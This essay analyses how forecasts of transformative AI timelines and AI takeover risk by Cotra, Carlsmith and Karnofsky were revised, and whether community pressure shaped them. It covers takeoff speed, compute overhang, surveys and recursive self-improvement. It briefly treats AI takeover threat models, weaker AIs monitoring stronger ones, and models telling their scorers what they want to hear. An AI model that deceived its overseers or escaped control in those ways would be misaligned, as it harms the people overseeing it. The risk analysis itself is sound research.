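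The fullest recent comparison is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It compares three worlds, in which AI takes over all the work of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It describes the risk of an AI takeover as quite likely lower in the later worlds, but doesn't estimate the size of the difference.

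The most obvious reason longer timelines would lower the risk is that safety research has more time to grow. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and people, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. More years also allow more progress in mathematics, cybersecurity and other fields that might help. Carlsmith's 40% on alignment relied a little on having fifty years, but he mentioned them only in a parenthesis, and his other reasons don't depend on time. A forecaster who no longer assumes fifty years should raise the 40%, though probably not by much.

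Governments and other institutions would also have less time. In Forethought's 2027 world, most industries have hardly adopted AI, the American government has made no major investment in safety research, and no binding international agreement exists. Some readers of Cotra's update were less gloomy. One pointed out that governments shut down much of social life within weeks in 2020, and that chip factories are so few and expensive that states could easily control them. Another replied that the pandemic response soon weakened and that people would not react to AI until it was too late. Extra years help only if somebody uses them, and on climate change, Carlsmith's example, governments let decades go by.

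In its strongest argument, Forethought expects takeoff, the transition from AI at about today's level to AI far more capable than people, to be faster if AI arrives early, for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips and expanding chip production. Software improves fastest and is probably the easiest of the three to automate, so an early takeoff would probably come mainly from better software. Second, if improvements in AI are easy to find, AI will arrive early and then keep improving quickly.

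A fast takeoff is bad for safety because many of the best plans use weaker AI systems, which people have reason to trust, to monitor and train stronger ones. That works less well if the stronger systems get far ahead before anyone has set up the monitoring. Carlsmith added that when abilities rise quickly, a lead of a few months may give a developer a much larger advantage than usual. Competitors who know this have more reason to hurry.

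### Why early AI might be safer

The main counterargument, which Forethought calls the most convincing, is that the current kind of AI "might be unusually safe". Today's models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they understand what people value before anyone trains them to act on it. A system that learned only by trying to win strategy games like StarCraft would not have this understanding. If advanced AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble today's systems. Karnofsky's point that open-ended training would have less time to become normal supports the same conclusion. Early arrival also makes today's experiments more informative about those advanced systems.

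I think this argument is good but limited. A model can understand human values without acting on them, and it needs the same understanding to tell its scorers what they want to hear. Cotra's story about Magma and Alex described the ordinary methods of 2022, applied soon and on a large scale. Familiarity should therefore make a forecaster more confident in whatever the evidence about current systems suggests, which could mean more worry or less.

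Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in February 2023 that it would be safest for AI to come soon and takeoff to be slow. One reason he gave in *Planning for AGI and beyond* was that an earlier arrival would mean a smaller "compute overhang", the stock of computing hardware that exists but is not yet used for advanced AI. If developers wait while chips get cheaper, there will be a great deal of hardware to run the first dangerous system on, and a small advance in software could quickly lead to a very large number of fast AI systems. Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, so after a ten-year delay the same budget would run sixteen times as many copies.

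On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call hardware overhang a pretty bad argument for racing ahead (*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*). They think going faster would be suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to align AI. This objection is decisive only for someone who already shares their view of alignment.

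A more practical objection is that Altman has been trying to get more chips. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* points out that a person who wants to build AI early because chips are scarce should not also be trying to make them plentiful. Its author later commented under the essay that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Even if these chips will not sit idle and so don't add to the overhang, as Altman might reply, a world with many more chips still gives the first dangerous system more to run on or steal, and the early date no longer provides the protection he claimed for it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also predicted that even a transition that starts slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages.

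Altman and Forethought seem to contradict each other about takeoff because they are answering different questions. Altman was asking what happens if developers choose to go faster while the difficulty of building AI stays the same. Forethought is partly asking what we would learn from an early date, which is that AI was easier to improve than people had thought. Altman's question is the relevant one for a company deciding on its strategy, but Cotra was not choosing a date. Her main reason for a shorter timeline was the lower bar for transformative AI, which assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. That is a reason to expect a fast takeoff as well as an early one, so her revision should raise the conditional risk somewhat.

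Altman also thought that coordination would be easier if AI came soon, and there are some reasons to agree. Forethought expects American companies that already lead the field to build the first such systems if they arrive in 2027, whereas by 2045 China is about equally likely to be ahead. The AI safety community also has close ties to the current leaders and may have none to their successors. But even a small number of competitors can race, and Karnofsky doubts that many of Anthropic's rivals want to slow down.

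For safety research, the last few months before advanced AI may matter more than the years before them. OpenAI said in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. In 2022, Cotra was considering whether fairly limited AI systems could make very fast progress on alignment in the months or year before other systems became able to take over. If most of the useful work happens then, losing ten earlier years would do much less harm than it seems.

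This is less reassuring if the final period is shorter when it comes early, as Forethought expects in the 2027 world. There would then be little time to use human-level AI under human control before something much more powerful followed. Some research also has to happen in order because one result depends on the last, and adding workers at the end doesn't help with that. The argument therefore supports a smaller increase in risk from an early arrival, but still an increase.

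On balance, the case that early arrival increases the danger is stronger, mostly because early arrival is linked to fast takeoff, but the size of the increase is much harder to estimate. None of these authors has measured it. If early arrival is twice as dangerous as late arrival, which seems a reasonable guess, Carlsmith's total comes to around 7%.

### What a moderate optimist loses

If only the timelines shorten, a moderate optimist's overall risk estimate rises from 5% to somewhere between 6% and 8%. She can still say that once the systems exist, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is better than nine in ten, but she can no longer count on decades of research to solve whatever present methods can't.

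If the conditional risk rises too, she can no longer make that claim about what happens once the systems exist. Suppose she raises both 40% credences to 50% and puts arrival by 2070 at 90%. Her overall estimate is then about 11%, and her conditional risk is over 12%. The two numbers are close because she now gives only a 10% chance that nobody builds the systems by 2070. In 2021 a person could be fairly relaxed about AI because she doubted it would come, as Wallace did, or because she expected people to handle it well. Cotra's median is now in the early 2030s, and forecasters who share her timeline have only the second reason.

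The effect on people's decisions is smaller than one might expect from these numbers. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she was unsure how much shifts within the range she had been considering mattered for decisions. Her career already made sense on the longer timeline and looked as good or better on the shorter one. In theory Open Philanthropy should have moved money from pandemic prevention to AI, but it already wanted to spend more on AI than it did and lacked the people to find and assess grants. She expected the main change to be that she would express more urgency when recruiting.

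Larger differences in dates do affect decisions. Forethought thinks that outreach to high school and university students is much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045, and that detailed plans using existing safety techniques are most valuable if it happens by 2027. It advises experienced researchers who can start now to focus on the early scenarios. It advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because they need time to spend large sums well.

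## Did evidence or community pressure move the authors?

Cotra suspected that social pressure had affected her timelines in both directions. Near the end of her 2022 update, she wrote that much of the variation in people's stated timelines comes from "messy psychological stuff", and she described her own.

One pressure on Cotra was to stay close to her old view. A forecaster who makes a big change invites people to wonder how reasonable she was before. If she changes only a little, she keeps some credit in case the old view turns out to be right. Cotra thought she might be making this calculation unconsciously, in which case she should have shortened her timeline further. Carlsmith had a similar worry about sceptics who become alarmed and then understate how much they have changed their minds.

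Cotra also felt pressure from her friends. Most of the people around her felt in their gut that AI was coming soon, and this probably helped many of them justify staking their careers on AI risk. Her own career choices also looked better on the new dates. For two years she constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although she thought nearly everyone else, including economists and machine learning researchers, would have told her the opposite. She admitted she wasn't as curious about their objections as she probably should be. She also spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI develops quickly, since slower ones are harder to picture and have less emotional pull.

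Cotra's friends could have influenced her even if she had no wish to please them. She heard criticism from almost only one side, and by her own account she changed her mind mostly through thinking and talking. Someone who weighs each argument fairly can still reach the wrong conclusion if nearly all the arguments come from one side. Nobody can tell from her account how many years either a wish to please her friends or the one-sided criticism moved her forecast.

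A participant in a later forum discussion of timelines was even more open about social influence. This person still found AI agents useless and wondered whether impressive benchmark results would matter less in practice than enthusiasts expected, but was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that this was not a big deal.

### One circle of advisers

Besides Shulman, Cotra thanks alignment researcher Paul Christiano, her colleague Tom Davidson, and Daniel Kokotajlo in her update. Kokotajlo had also reviewed Carlsmith's report and influenced Carlsmith's 2023 essay. Karnofsky later said Kokotajlo had been more right than he was in an old exchange about dates. So Kokotajlo, who had short timelines and a very high estimate of the risk, had argued with all three authors before they revised or restated their views.

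Cotra also influenced other forecasters. Kokotajlo regards his own forecasts as building on hers, and one person remembered a 2022 talk in which he argued for ten-year timelines and said that he stood on her shoulders. Carlsmith had taken his dates partly from Cotra, and Karnofsky took his favourite forecasting method and most of his argument about takeover from her. The three revisions are therefore not independent evidence. They show that three careful people found the same arguments persuasive. That is some evidence for the arguments, because the three could have rejected them, but it is much weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be.

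A reader of Cotra's update noticed that Cotra, the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave very different arguments about timelines yet arrived at similar median years. The reader found all the arguments weak and thought everybody could easily be wrong at the same time. Several good methods can lead to the same answer, but when people who constantly talk to each other agree on the number and disagree about the reasons, some of them probably adopted the number before they had reasons for it.

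### Were the original numbers too low?

Other critics have made the opposite charge, that social pressure shaped the 2020 and 2021 estimates and that the later ones are closer to an honest opinion. Rob Bensinger made it in April 2021, in a comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, before any of the three had publicly changed their minds. His general complaint was that people in effective altruism had a record of giving low numbers for AI risk in their public writing.

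One of Bensinger's examples was Karnofsky's 2016 statement that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years, which didn't say how high the chance might be. A lower bound is easy to defend and was enough to justify the grants, but readers remember it as the estimate. Another was the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger believed, from private correspondence, that more than 80% of specialists would have said over 10%. The wording of a 2019 essay by Christiano also led journalists to conclude that he thought a sudden or violent takeover unlikely. Bensinger compared these cases to experts who played down their worries in the first weeks of COVID-19. Each may have had a sensible reason, but together they gave the public a badly skewed picture.

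Carlsmith replied that Bensinger's claim about specialists didn't fit his own evidence, since he had consulted a number of them. Another reader offered to bet against Bensinger's claim. Carlsmith also didn't think that AI safety researchers had the standing of, say, the scientists on the UN's climate panel, partly because the people who join the field already find the danger convincing. He agreed that a cautious reader should pay most attention to the high estimates, but he wanted to keep that separate from the question of what was most likely. He thought a writer could err by inflating a number for safety's sake as easily as by shrinking it to avoid looking alarmist. He said he had tried to do neither, and that biases in both directions were hard to eliminate.

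He may have left the total too low even without social pressure. In the same reply he named ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe without all six of his steps holding. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. He thought such cases made up at most about half of the risk. If they did make up half, 5% for the six steps would mean a total of 10%, but his report allowed only a percentage point or two for them.

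Karnofsky's published dates fit Bensinger's description better. A reply in the later dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs is evidently his, because its author says he oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. It quotes the ranges around his 2021 estimates. He gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, could sympathise with someone who said 40% or 50%, and would have had a hard time understanding anyone who went below 10%. His best-known figure was thus the lowest one he found reasonable. He wasn't hiding anything, since he had published the whole range, but people who repeated only the headline figure left out the higher probabilities he could sympathise with.

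### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

Yudkowsky revived the charge in December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed that the foundation had settled on a median timeline of thirty years or more and a risk of ruin below 10%, that these beliefs had controlled its grants, and that it had promoted them at the expense of better ones. He recalled its staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the views that would decide whether MIRI, which he co-founded, received money. He invited people to prove him wrong before he repeated this in public. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines or higher risk estimates had controlled substantial amounts of money before ChatGPT, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that it had tolerated dissenters or invited them to parties would not persuade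 him.

In the copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called the foundation's staff very earnest people who had failed at the difficult task of keeping the approval of funders and friends from shaping their forecasts. He did not accuse anyone of lying. Cotra had also worried about her friends' influence, but she thought they were pulling her toward shorter timelines.

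The replies seriously weakened the claim about grants. The commenter who had found Carlsmith's paper silly estimated that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risks than the reports gave, because staff thought they could do more good there. Karnofsky wrote that he had spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the foundation should do if only ten, five or three years remained. He also thought that a grantmaker can decide well with a mediocre forecast, much as a trader can know whether to buy a stock without a precise opinion about its future price. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and thought that when funders say the danger is far off and probably survivable, the researchers they pay know where their money comes from and write worse papers.

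One former grantee remembered asking a foundation staff member for an opinion while working at a research centre the foundation supported. The staff member wouldn't give one, because they didn't want the people they funded to adopt the foundation's beliefs, and the grantee found this frustrating. The grantee still thought that other people deferred to the foundation a great deal, mostly because of its reputation for careful thinking, and that rationalists deferred to Yudkowsky in the same way.

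Yudkowsky had also blamed "Oxford EAs", the effective altruists based around the university, and the replies to that charge included written records. In 2017 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had asked eight members of the Future of Humanity Institute to each draw a curve of how likely human-level AI was by each year, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle of the group was 2034. William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, said his own dates had been wrong but people shouldn't take him to represent Oxford. He remembered people close to Open Philanthropy as generally expecting AI sooner than Cotra's report did.

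That memory weakens Yudkowsky's case about the money but strengthens his case about the publications. If many insiders expected AI sooner than the reports said, the foundation's most visible forecasts understated the concern within it. One innocent explanation is that each report reflects its author's own view, which will not be the average view at the foundation. In footnotes to her report, Cotra said that advisers she respected had shorter timelines.

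One commenter had a less innocent recollection, of a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to the foundation. The speakers took short timelines seriously and asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that if word got out, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. This is a single anonymous memory, and the motive it describes is fear of starting a race, not fear of embarrassment, but the effect on what the public read would have been the same.

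Another commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the foundation worried that associating with MIRI would hurt its credibility. According to this commenter, the foundation wrote in its report on a MIRI grant that it could have given between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and chose the smallest amount for signalling reasons. If the commenter remembers the report correctly, concern for appearances affected the size of at least one grant.

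Owen Cotton-Barratt, another researcher from the Oxford group, defended the reports as honest attempts to show the reasoning so that others could argue with it. He granted that it was "kinda" confounding for the authors to work at a large funder, but thought this mattered less than getting the work done at all.

### How much room the spreadsheet left

A critic of Scott Alexander's review of the forecast applied Yudkowsky's suspicion to the calculation itself. The critic suggested that social pressure might already have roughly fixed what answer would sound reasonable, so that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted some other input until the date looked sensible again. Alexander had considered this but come to believe it less, because Cotra had only one study of algorithmic progress available and he thought most of her other inputs had turned out well. The critic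 answered that Cotra had found several other things to change in her own update, so she must have had some freedom in her choices in 2020.

Cotra did have a lot of freedom, as her own alternative scenarios show. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets them out. The post's best guess for 2036 is 18%, slightly above the 15% that Cotra quoted in 2022 as her old figure.

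| Chance of transformative AI | Conservative inputs | Best guess | Aggressive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

Cotra's 2022 median of 2040 matches her aggressive median from 2020. Her probability for 2036 rose to 35%, which is closer to the 2020 aggressive figure than to her best guess that year. Since she already considered the aggressive estimate defensible, a little new evidence or a little social pressure could have produced the change.

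One reason to be suspicious of Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 is that it was thirty years away. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander recalls Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI are always about thirty years away from the day they are made. Thirty years sounds neither starry-eyed nor dismissive, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then. Plenty of honest calculations could give that answer, and Cotra had a hundred-odd pages of reasoning behind hers, but someone who wanted to sound reasonable would give it too. Her revision doesn't fit the pattern, because a forecaster following Platt's Law would have said 2052 in 2022, and Cotra said 2040.

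### Whether the stated reasons held up

Reasons that an author finds after her friends have changed her mind should hold up less well than reasons that caused the change. Cotra's have held up fairly well. She said that progress on some benchmarks had beaten the forecasts, and Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher who had commissioned some of those forecasts, confirmed this in the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Nearly all his forecasters had underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, including some very good ones who specialised in AI. The better ones adjusted quickly after the first surprise and were mostly accurate from then on. Steinhardt pointed out that Open Philanthropy had paid for the forecasts, but the results on MATH did not depend on who was paying. Deep learning also kept scaling, and ChatGPT soon removed one of Cotra's reasons for caution.

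Cotra's most important reason, the lower bar for transformative AI, is harder to check, since benchmark scores can't show whether automating AI research would quickly lead to everything else. She also missed the best reason for moving, which was that her 2020 forecast assumed too little algorithmic progress. This record fits both a forecaster who was drifting toward her friends' dates and collecting arguments on the way, and one who had good grounds for feeling that her number was too high. In either case, her friends were right about the direction. Some of them had thought about the question for years, so their opinion was evidence, and Cotra would have been wrong to ignore it in order to look independent.

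Carlsmith said he revised his estimate because 5% didn't fit the fear he expected to feel later. That reason is easier to check because it is arithmetic, but arithmetic can't explain why he kept the fear and dropped the 5%. That was a judgement, and it was also the more comfortable one to make in an organisation where many colleagues had higher estimates than his.

Some people doubt that Cotra's dates needed correcting. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, pointed out in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum that her definition of transformative AI requires the world economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year, more than doubling within four years. Most economists consider even 6% implausible this century. Barnett still thought a median around 2050 was reasonable for transformative AI by that definition, and his own was about 2045. Another commenter said nobody can yet call a forecast of AI's arrival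 or of human ruin bad, because neither has happened.

In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and in December 2022 he suggested that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. One commenter took these half-joking remarks to imply a median of 2028 to 2030. He compared this with Cotra's forecast, which he extended to 2056 to cover AI that could kill everyone and run the economy alone. By this comparison, Yudkowsky wins if such AI arrives before about 2037, which the commenter thought 55% likely, and Cotra wins if it arrives later. Yudkowsky objected that he had never offered a date. He had said that nobody knew when it would happen, that Cotra's premises were false, and that if anyone insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long.

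That is a good answer to the commenter's scoring, and it also shows that pressure can work on pessimists, since forecasters who expect AI very soon have an audience too. The commenter thought Cotra deserved some credit for resisting the short timelines of well-known people in the AI safety community, in case those timelines turn out to be wrong.

### Before ChatGPT

None of the three was following public opinion. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in a note dated May 2022. In August, Cotra published her shorter timeline and Karnofsky first gave his range of 10% to 90% for the risk of takeover. Worrying about AI became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

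Davidson's report on how quickly AI could take off was close to final before ChatGPT came out, according to a former grantee who worked on the engineering of its model. The report looks like an exception because Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT, and it gave much shorter timelines than Cotra's original. But the former grantee says that Davidson had the model's basic structure and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and spent the next year adding features, collecting comments and checking the results. The former grantee added that a cynic ought to believe this, because a slow, timid institution could not have noticed that short timelines had become respectable, changed its strategy, and finished and published a long technical report in two months.

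The public mood is only one kind of pressure, however, and opinion within the forecasters' own community had changed earlier. Cotra wrote that in the two years before her update, very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and in at least some parts of the machine learning community. Opinion on LessWrong, where she published, might therefore have influenced her, though ChatGPT can't have.

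Even that is too simple, because there had been an earlier wave of alarm about short timelines. MacAskill remembers what he called the Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers began to argue that AI might be five years away. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had also frightened people. Many others, including close advisers to the foundation, thought AI would take ten to twenty years. Ord collected his eight curves that same year. When Cotra published a median of thirty years in 2020, she was disagreeing with many people in her own circle. If she was conforming to anyone, it was to academics and economists outside it, who would already have found thirty years bold. By 2022 she had moved most of the way toward what several people around her had believed since 2017.

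These dates suggest that the two accusations concern different audiences. An author has a reason to keep her numbers low when she writes for sceptical outsiders, and to raise them when she talks mostly to worried insiders. A commenter in the dispute made a similar point about institutions, saying that Open Philanthropy risked caring too much about whether it could convince outside experts, while MIRI risked listening only to a small and shrinking group whose opinions it respected.

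The circle did not always push its members toward more alarm. One forecaster's median date for human-level AI was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July 2025, and the last change came from corrections to a model. Karnofsky's estimates moved in two directions. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he gave new dates that his posts and interviews lack, putting more than a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so", about thirty years earlier than his 2021 median. But he also said that the top of his range for takeover risk would be lower than before, perhaps around 50% instead of 90%. Someone who was only absorbing the AI safety community's mood would have become more worried on both counts.

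By then, Karnofsky had also moved from a foundation that funded work on AI risk to a company that builds AI. The drop in his upper estimate could reflect the evidence he cites or the influence of his new colleagues, and the timing fits both.

### What people outside the circle expected

If events in AI justified shorter timelines, people with no ties to Cotra's friends should have shortened theirs too. The best comparison comes from two surveys by the researcher Katja Grace. In 2016 she asked people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, and 352 of them answered. In the summer of 2022, while Cotra was preparing her update, Grace asked a new sample identically worded questions. About 740 people answered, or 17% of those she asked, and only 45 of them had taken part in the first survey.

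Alexander compared the answers. These are some of the years by which the typical respondent gave AI a 50% chance of having reached the milestone.

| Milestone | Answer in 2016 | Answer in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2032 |
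| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 |

The expected date moved later for 27 of the 32 milestones. The median shift was three years over a six-year period, so the typical task came only three years closer in that time. Alexander thought many of the researchers were following Platt's Law, giving easy-sounding tasks a few years and harder ones a decade, regardless of when they were asked. Some of the 2022 answers were absurd. For example, respondents expected AI to beat champions at poker in 2027, though it had already done so in 2019.

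But the three tasks whose dates came forward sharply are at the top of the table and matter most for forecasting transformative AI. Researchers who had mostly never discussed timelines with Cotra moved their forecast for automating publishable mathematics forward by 29 years, in the same summer that she moved her median forward by ten. They can't have been reacting to ChatGPT, since the survey closed three months before its release. I would give this some weight, but less than the size of the shift would suggest, because the result for a single milestone is sensitive to who happens to answer.

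Wording can also change the answers to these surveys more than six years of events can. In 2016 Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, which she considered the same question, the median was 2138. The two answers differ by 77 years, while Cotra's whole revision was ten years. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question before. A survey like this can show that outsiders were surprised, but its dates for human-level AI are too unstable to show whether Cotra revised her forecast too far.

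Later events favour her more clearly. When Alexander graded the 2022 answers, nine of the milestones had arrived, all earlier than the typical respondent expected. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Within three months, ChatGPT alone reached five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. The errors in 2016, by contrast, had been small, with six too early and six too late. Outside opinion in 2022 was therefore far behind events, and anyone who had shortened her timeline to match them would have looked extreme by comparison.

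Professional forecasters did no better. In 2022, superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events, took part in a tournament on risks to humanity's survival, where they could consult subject experts. The figures here come from a participant in the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The superforecasters predicted that the largest AI training run would cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Two years before the tournament, Cotra's report had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025. Her much higher forecast on this question makes it hard to believe that the foundation's forecasts were unusually conservative.

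The participants also argued about the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Yudkowsky claimed that the superforecasters had given this a 1% chance of happening by 2025, but someone checked the tournament's report and found that they had given it at least 5%. Christiano had said 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. All these forecasts were too low and, as one would expect, the people who worried most about AI came closest.

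Yudkowsky also offered a social explanation for the superforecasters. Open Philanthropy had run a contest for critiques of its views on AI, and he said all the prize money went to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. He suggested that forecasters could tell which kind of disagreement the foundation wanted to hear. Another commenter replied that the foundation had run the contest only because another funder, FTX, had started it and then collapsed, and that the foundation didn't seem excited about the entries. It's easy to invent the opposite story, in which a foundation wants its forecasters to sound extreme so that it can look moderate. The simpler explanation is that almost everyone outside the circle underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to the same commenter, some of the foundation's advisers made unusually good returns by betting on faster progress, which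 suggests they really believed in it, whatever the reports said.

Metaculus is only a partial outside check on Cotra's forecasts. A commenter in the dispute noted that its users include a disproportionate number of people who worry about AI risk or work in AI, so any agreement with her comes partly from her own community. Metaculus does weight each forecaster by past success, and on AI questions it beats a crude statistical rule, though by less than on other subjects.

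### The same question about risk

The outside evidence on danger points the other way. When Carlsmith answered Bensinger in 2021, he recalled three public estimates: Ord's 10% by 2100, a 2008 survey's 5% for human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, and the median of 5%, with no end date, in Grace's 2016 survey of researchers. Carlsmith's 5% was ordinary by that standard, and it was higher than the median of the outside reviewers whom Open Philanthropy had asked to check his report. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI catastrophe a much lower probability than the foundation's staff did, and a lower one than the experts they talked to.

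Cotra moved toward a view that events soon led many people who had never met her to adopt, while Carlsmith moved further from what most outsiders thought and closer to his colleagues. That makes social influence a more serious possibility in his case but doesn't prove it. Outsiders can find out that AI has passed an exam, but no comparable event in 2022 could have shown machine learning researchers or superforecasters whether AI would escape human control. Most of them had spent a few minutes on that question, and Carlsmith had spent more than a year.

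The outsiders' low numbers are also hard to interpret because they combine beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive with beliefs about how dangerous it will be. A forecaster who expects the largest training run of 2050 to cost $300 million doesn't expect anything like transformative AI by then, and will give a low probability of catastrophe whatever she thinks about alignment. David Wallace's overall figure was low for the same reason. Yudkowsky suspected that the superforecasters had relied on the rule that dramatic things rarely happen, which usually serves them well, in a case it didn't fit. If he is right, their estimates of the danger deserve less weight now that their estimates of the pace have proved wrong. But only a separate question about the risk once such systems exist would show whether they had disagreed with Carlsmith about anything except the date.

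## Which optimistic premises have survived?

The moderate picture has to be judged by events, because the three authors' motives can't show whether it was right. Each of its six premises is a claim about how AI would develop or how people would handle it, and 2025 and 2026 brought evidence on all six. That evidence varies in quality, from measurements that outsiders can check to a company's opinion of a product it sells.

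### Long runway

The revisions weakened the premise of long timelines more than any other. Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to the early 2030s, and Karnofsky moved his by about thirty years.

Measured progress supports the upward revisions. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In the past, the index has risen about 6.5 points each time the computation behind a model grew 2.7 times, so a 16-point gain corresponds to about twelve times as much computation. Anthropic had released a successor to Opus 4.8 by late July 2026, so the gain took at most 17 months. By this crude conversion, computation grew at least 5.7 times a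 year, well above the 3.6 times a year in Cotra's model.

The gap is widest on algorithms, the input Cotra had studied least. Between 2019 and 2026, the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700. At the rate Cotra assumed, 1.3 times a year, it would have fallen by a factor of about six. Estimates of the recent rate vary widely, from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year when counting everything developers do to improve a model, but even the lowest is above hers.

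The best evidence that transformative AI is still far off is how little the rest of the economy has changed. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, and the survey shows no sign of that beginning. But since 2022 she has expected the change to start inside AI research, in which case it would reach most firms late. AI could become far better at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as improving algorithms, while output elsewhere hardly changed.

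Transformative AI may still be decades away, and Matthew Barnett's forecast of about 2045 is reasonable under Cotra's strict economic definition. But moderate optimism assumed that a wait of decades was likely, and that premise has not survived. Cotra and Karnofsky have both abandoned it, and the yearly growth rate that produced Cotra's date was far too low.

### Gradual progress

Cotra's lower bar for transformative AI weakened this premise, because that bar relies on AI speeding up its own development. Karnofsky, by contrast, was reassured that AI had spent years near human level without becoming able to take over.

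So far the evidence supports Karnofsky. The Epoch index has risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power across many orders of magnitude. This trend could end if AI enters a loop in which better algorithms make it more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues asked when such a loop would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Ordinary technologies such as farming and chip-making, by contrast, have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at a steady rate, because ideas get harder to find.

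Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is more than one.

- The return on research is how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1.
- The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold improvement.
- The effect of capability on research is how much one more index point adds to research effort. Nobody has measured it.

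The product reaches one if the unmeasured number is 1/6.5, or about 15%. Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the product would have reached one if switching to the newer model had made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

They guessed how close that is from a survey of Anthropic engineers, who said that Claude had made them four times as productive. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly found any gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. The real figure is probably lower, because people overrate such gains and research needs chips as well as labour. A survey of technical workers by METR, where Cotra and Cunningham both work, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points.

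The margin is thinner than this suggests. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return on research roughly doubles and the threshold drops to about 7%, below 9%. That calculation combines the highest estimate of progress with a productivity figure that is almost certainly too high, so it is weak evidence that the loop has already closed. Still, the published estimates vary enough to support either answer. The missing number is also probably rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

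A self-sustaining loop might still run out quickly. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would only halve, and further savings would have to come from the other step. Better algorithms have also helped large models more than small ones, so developers may need new chips to benefit from what their AI discovers. Those chips need data centres, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. However, in May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028.

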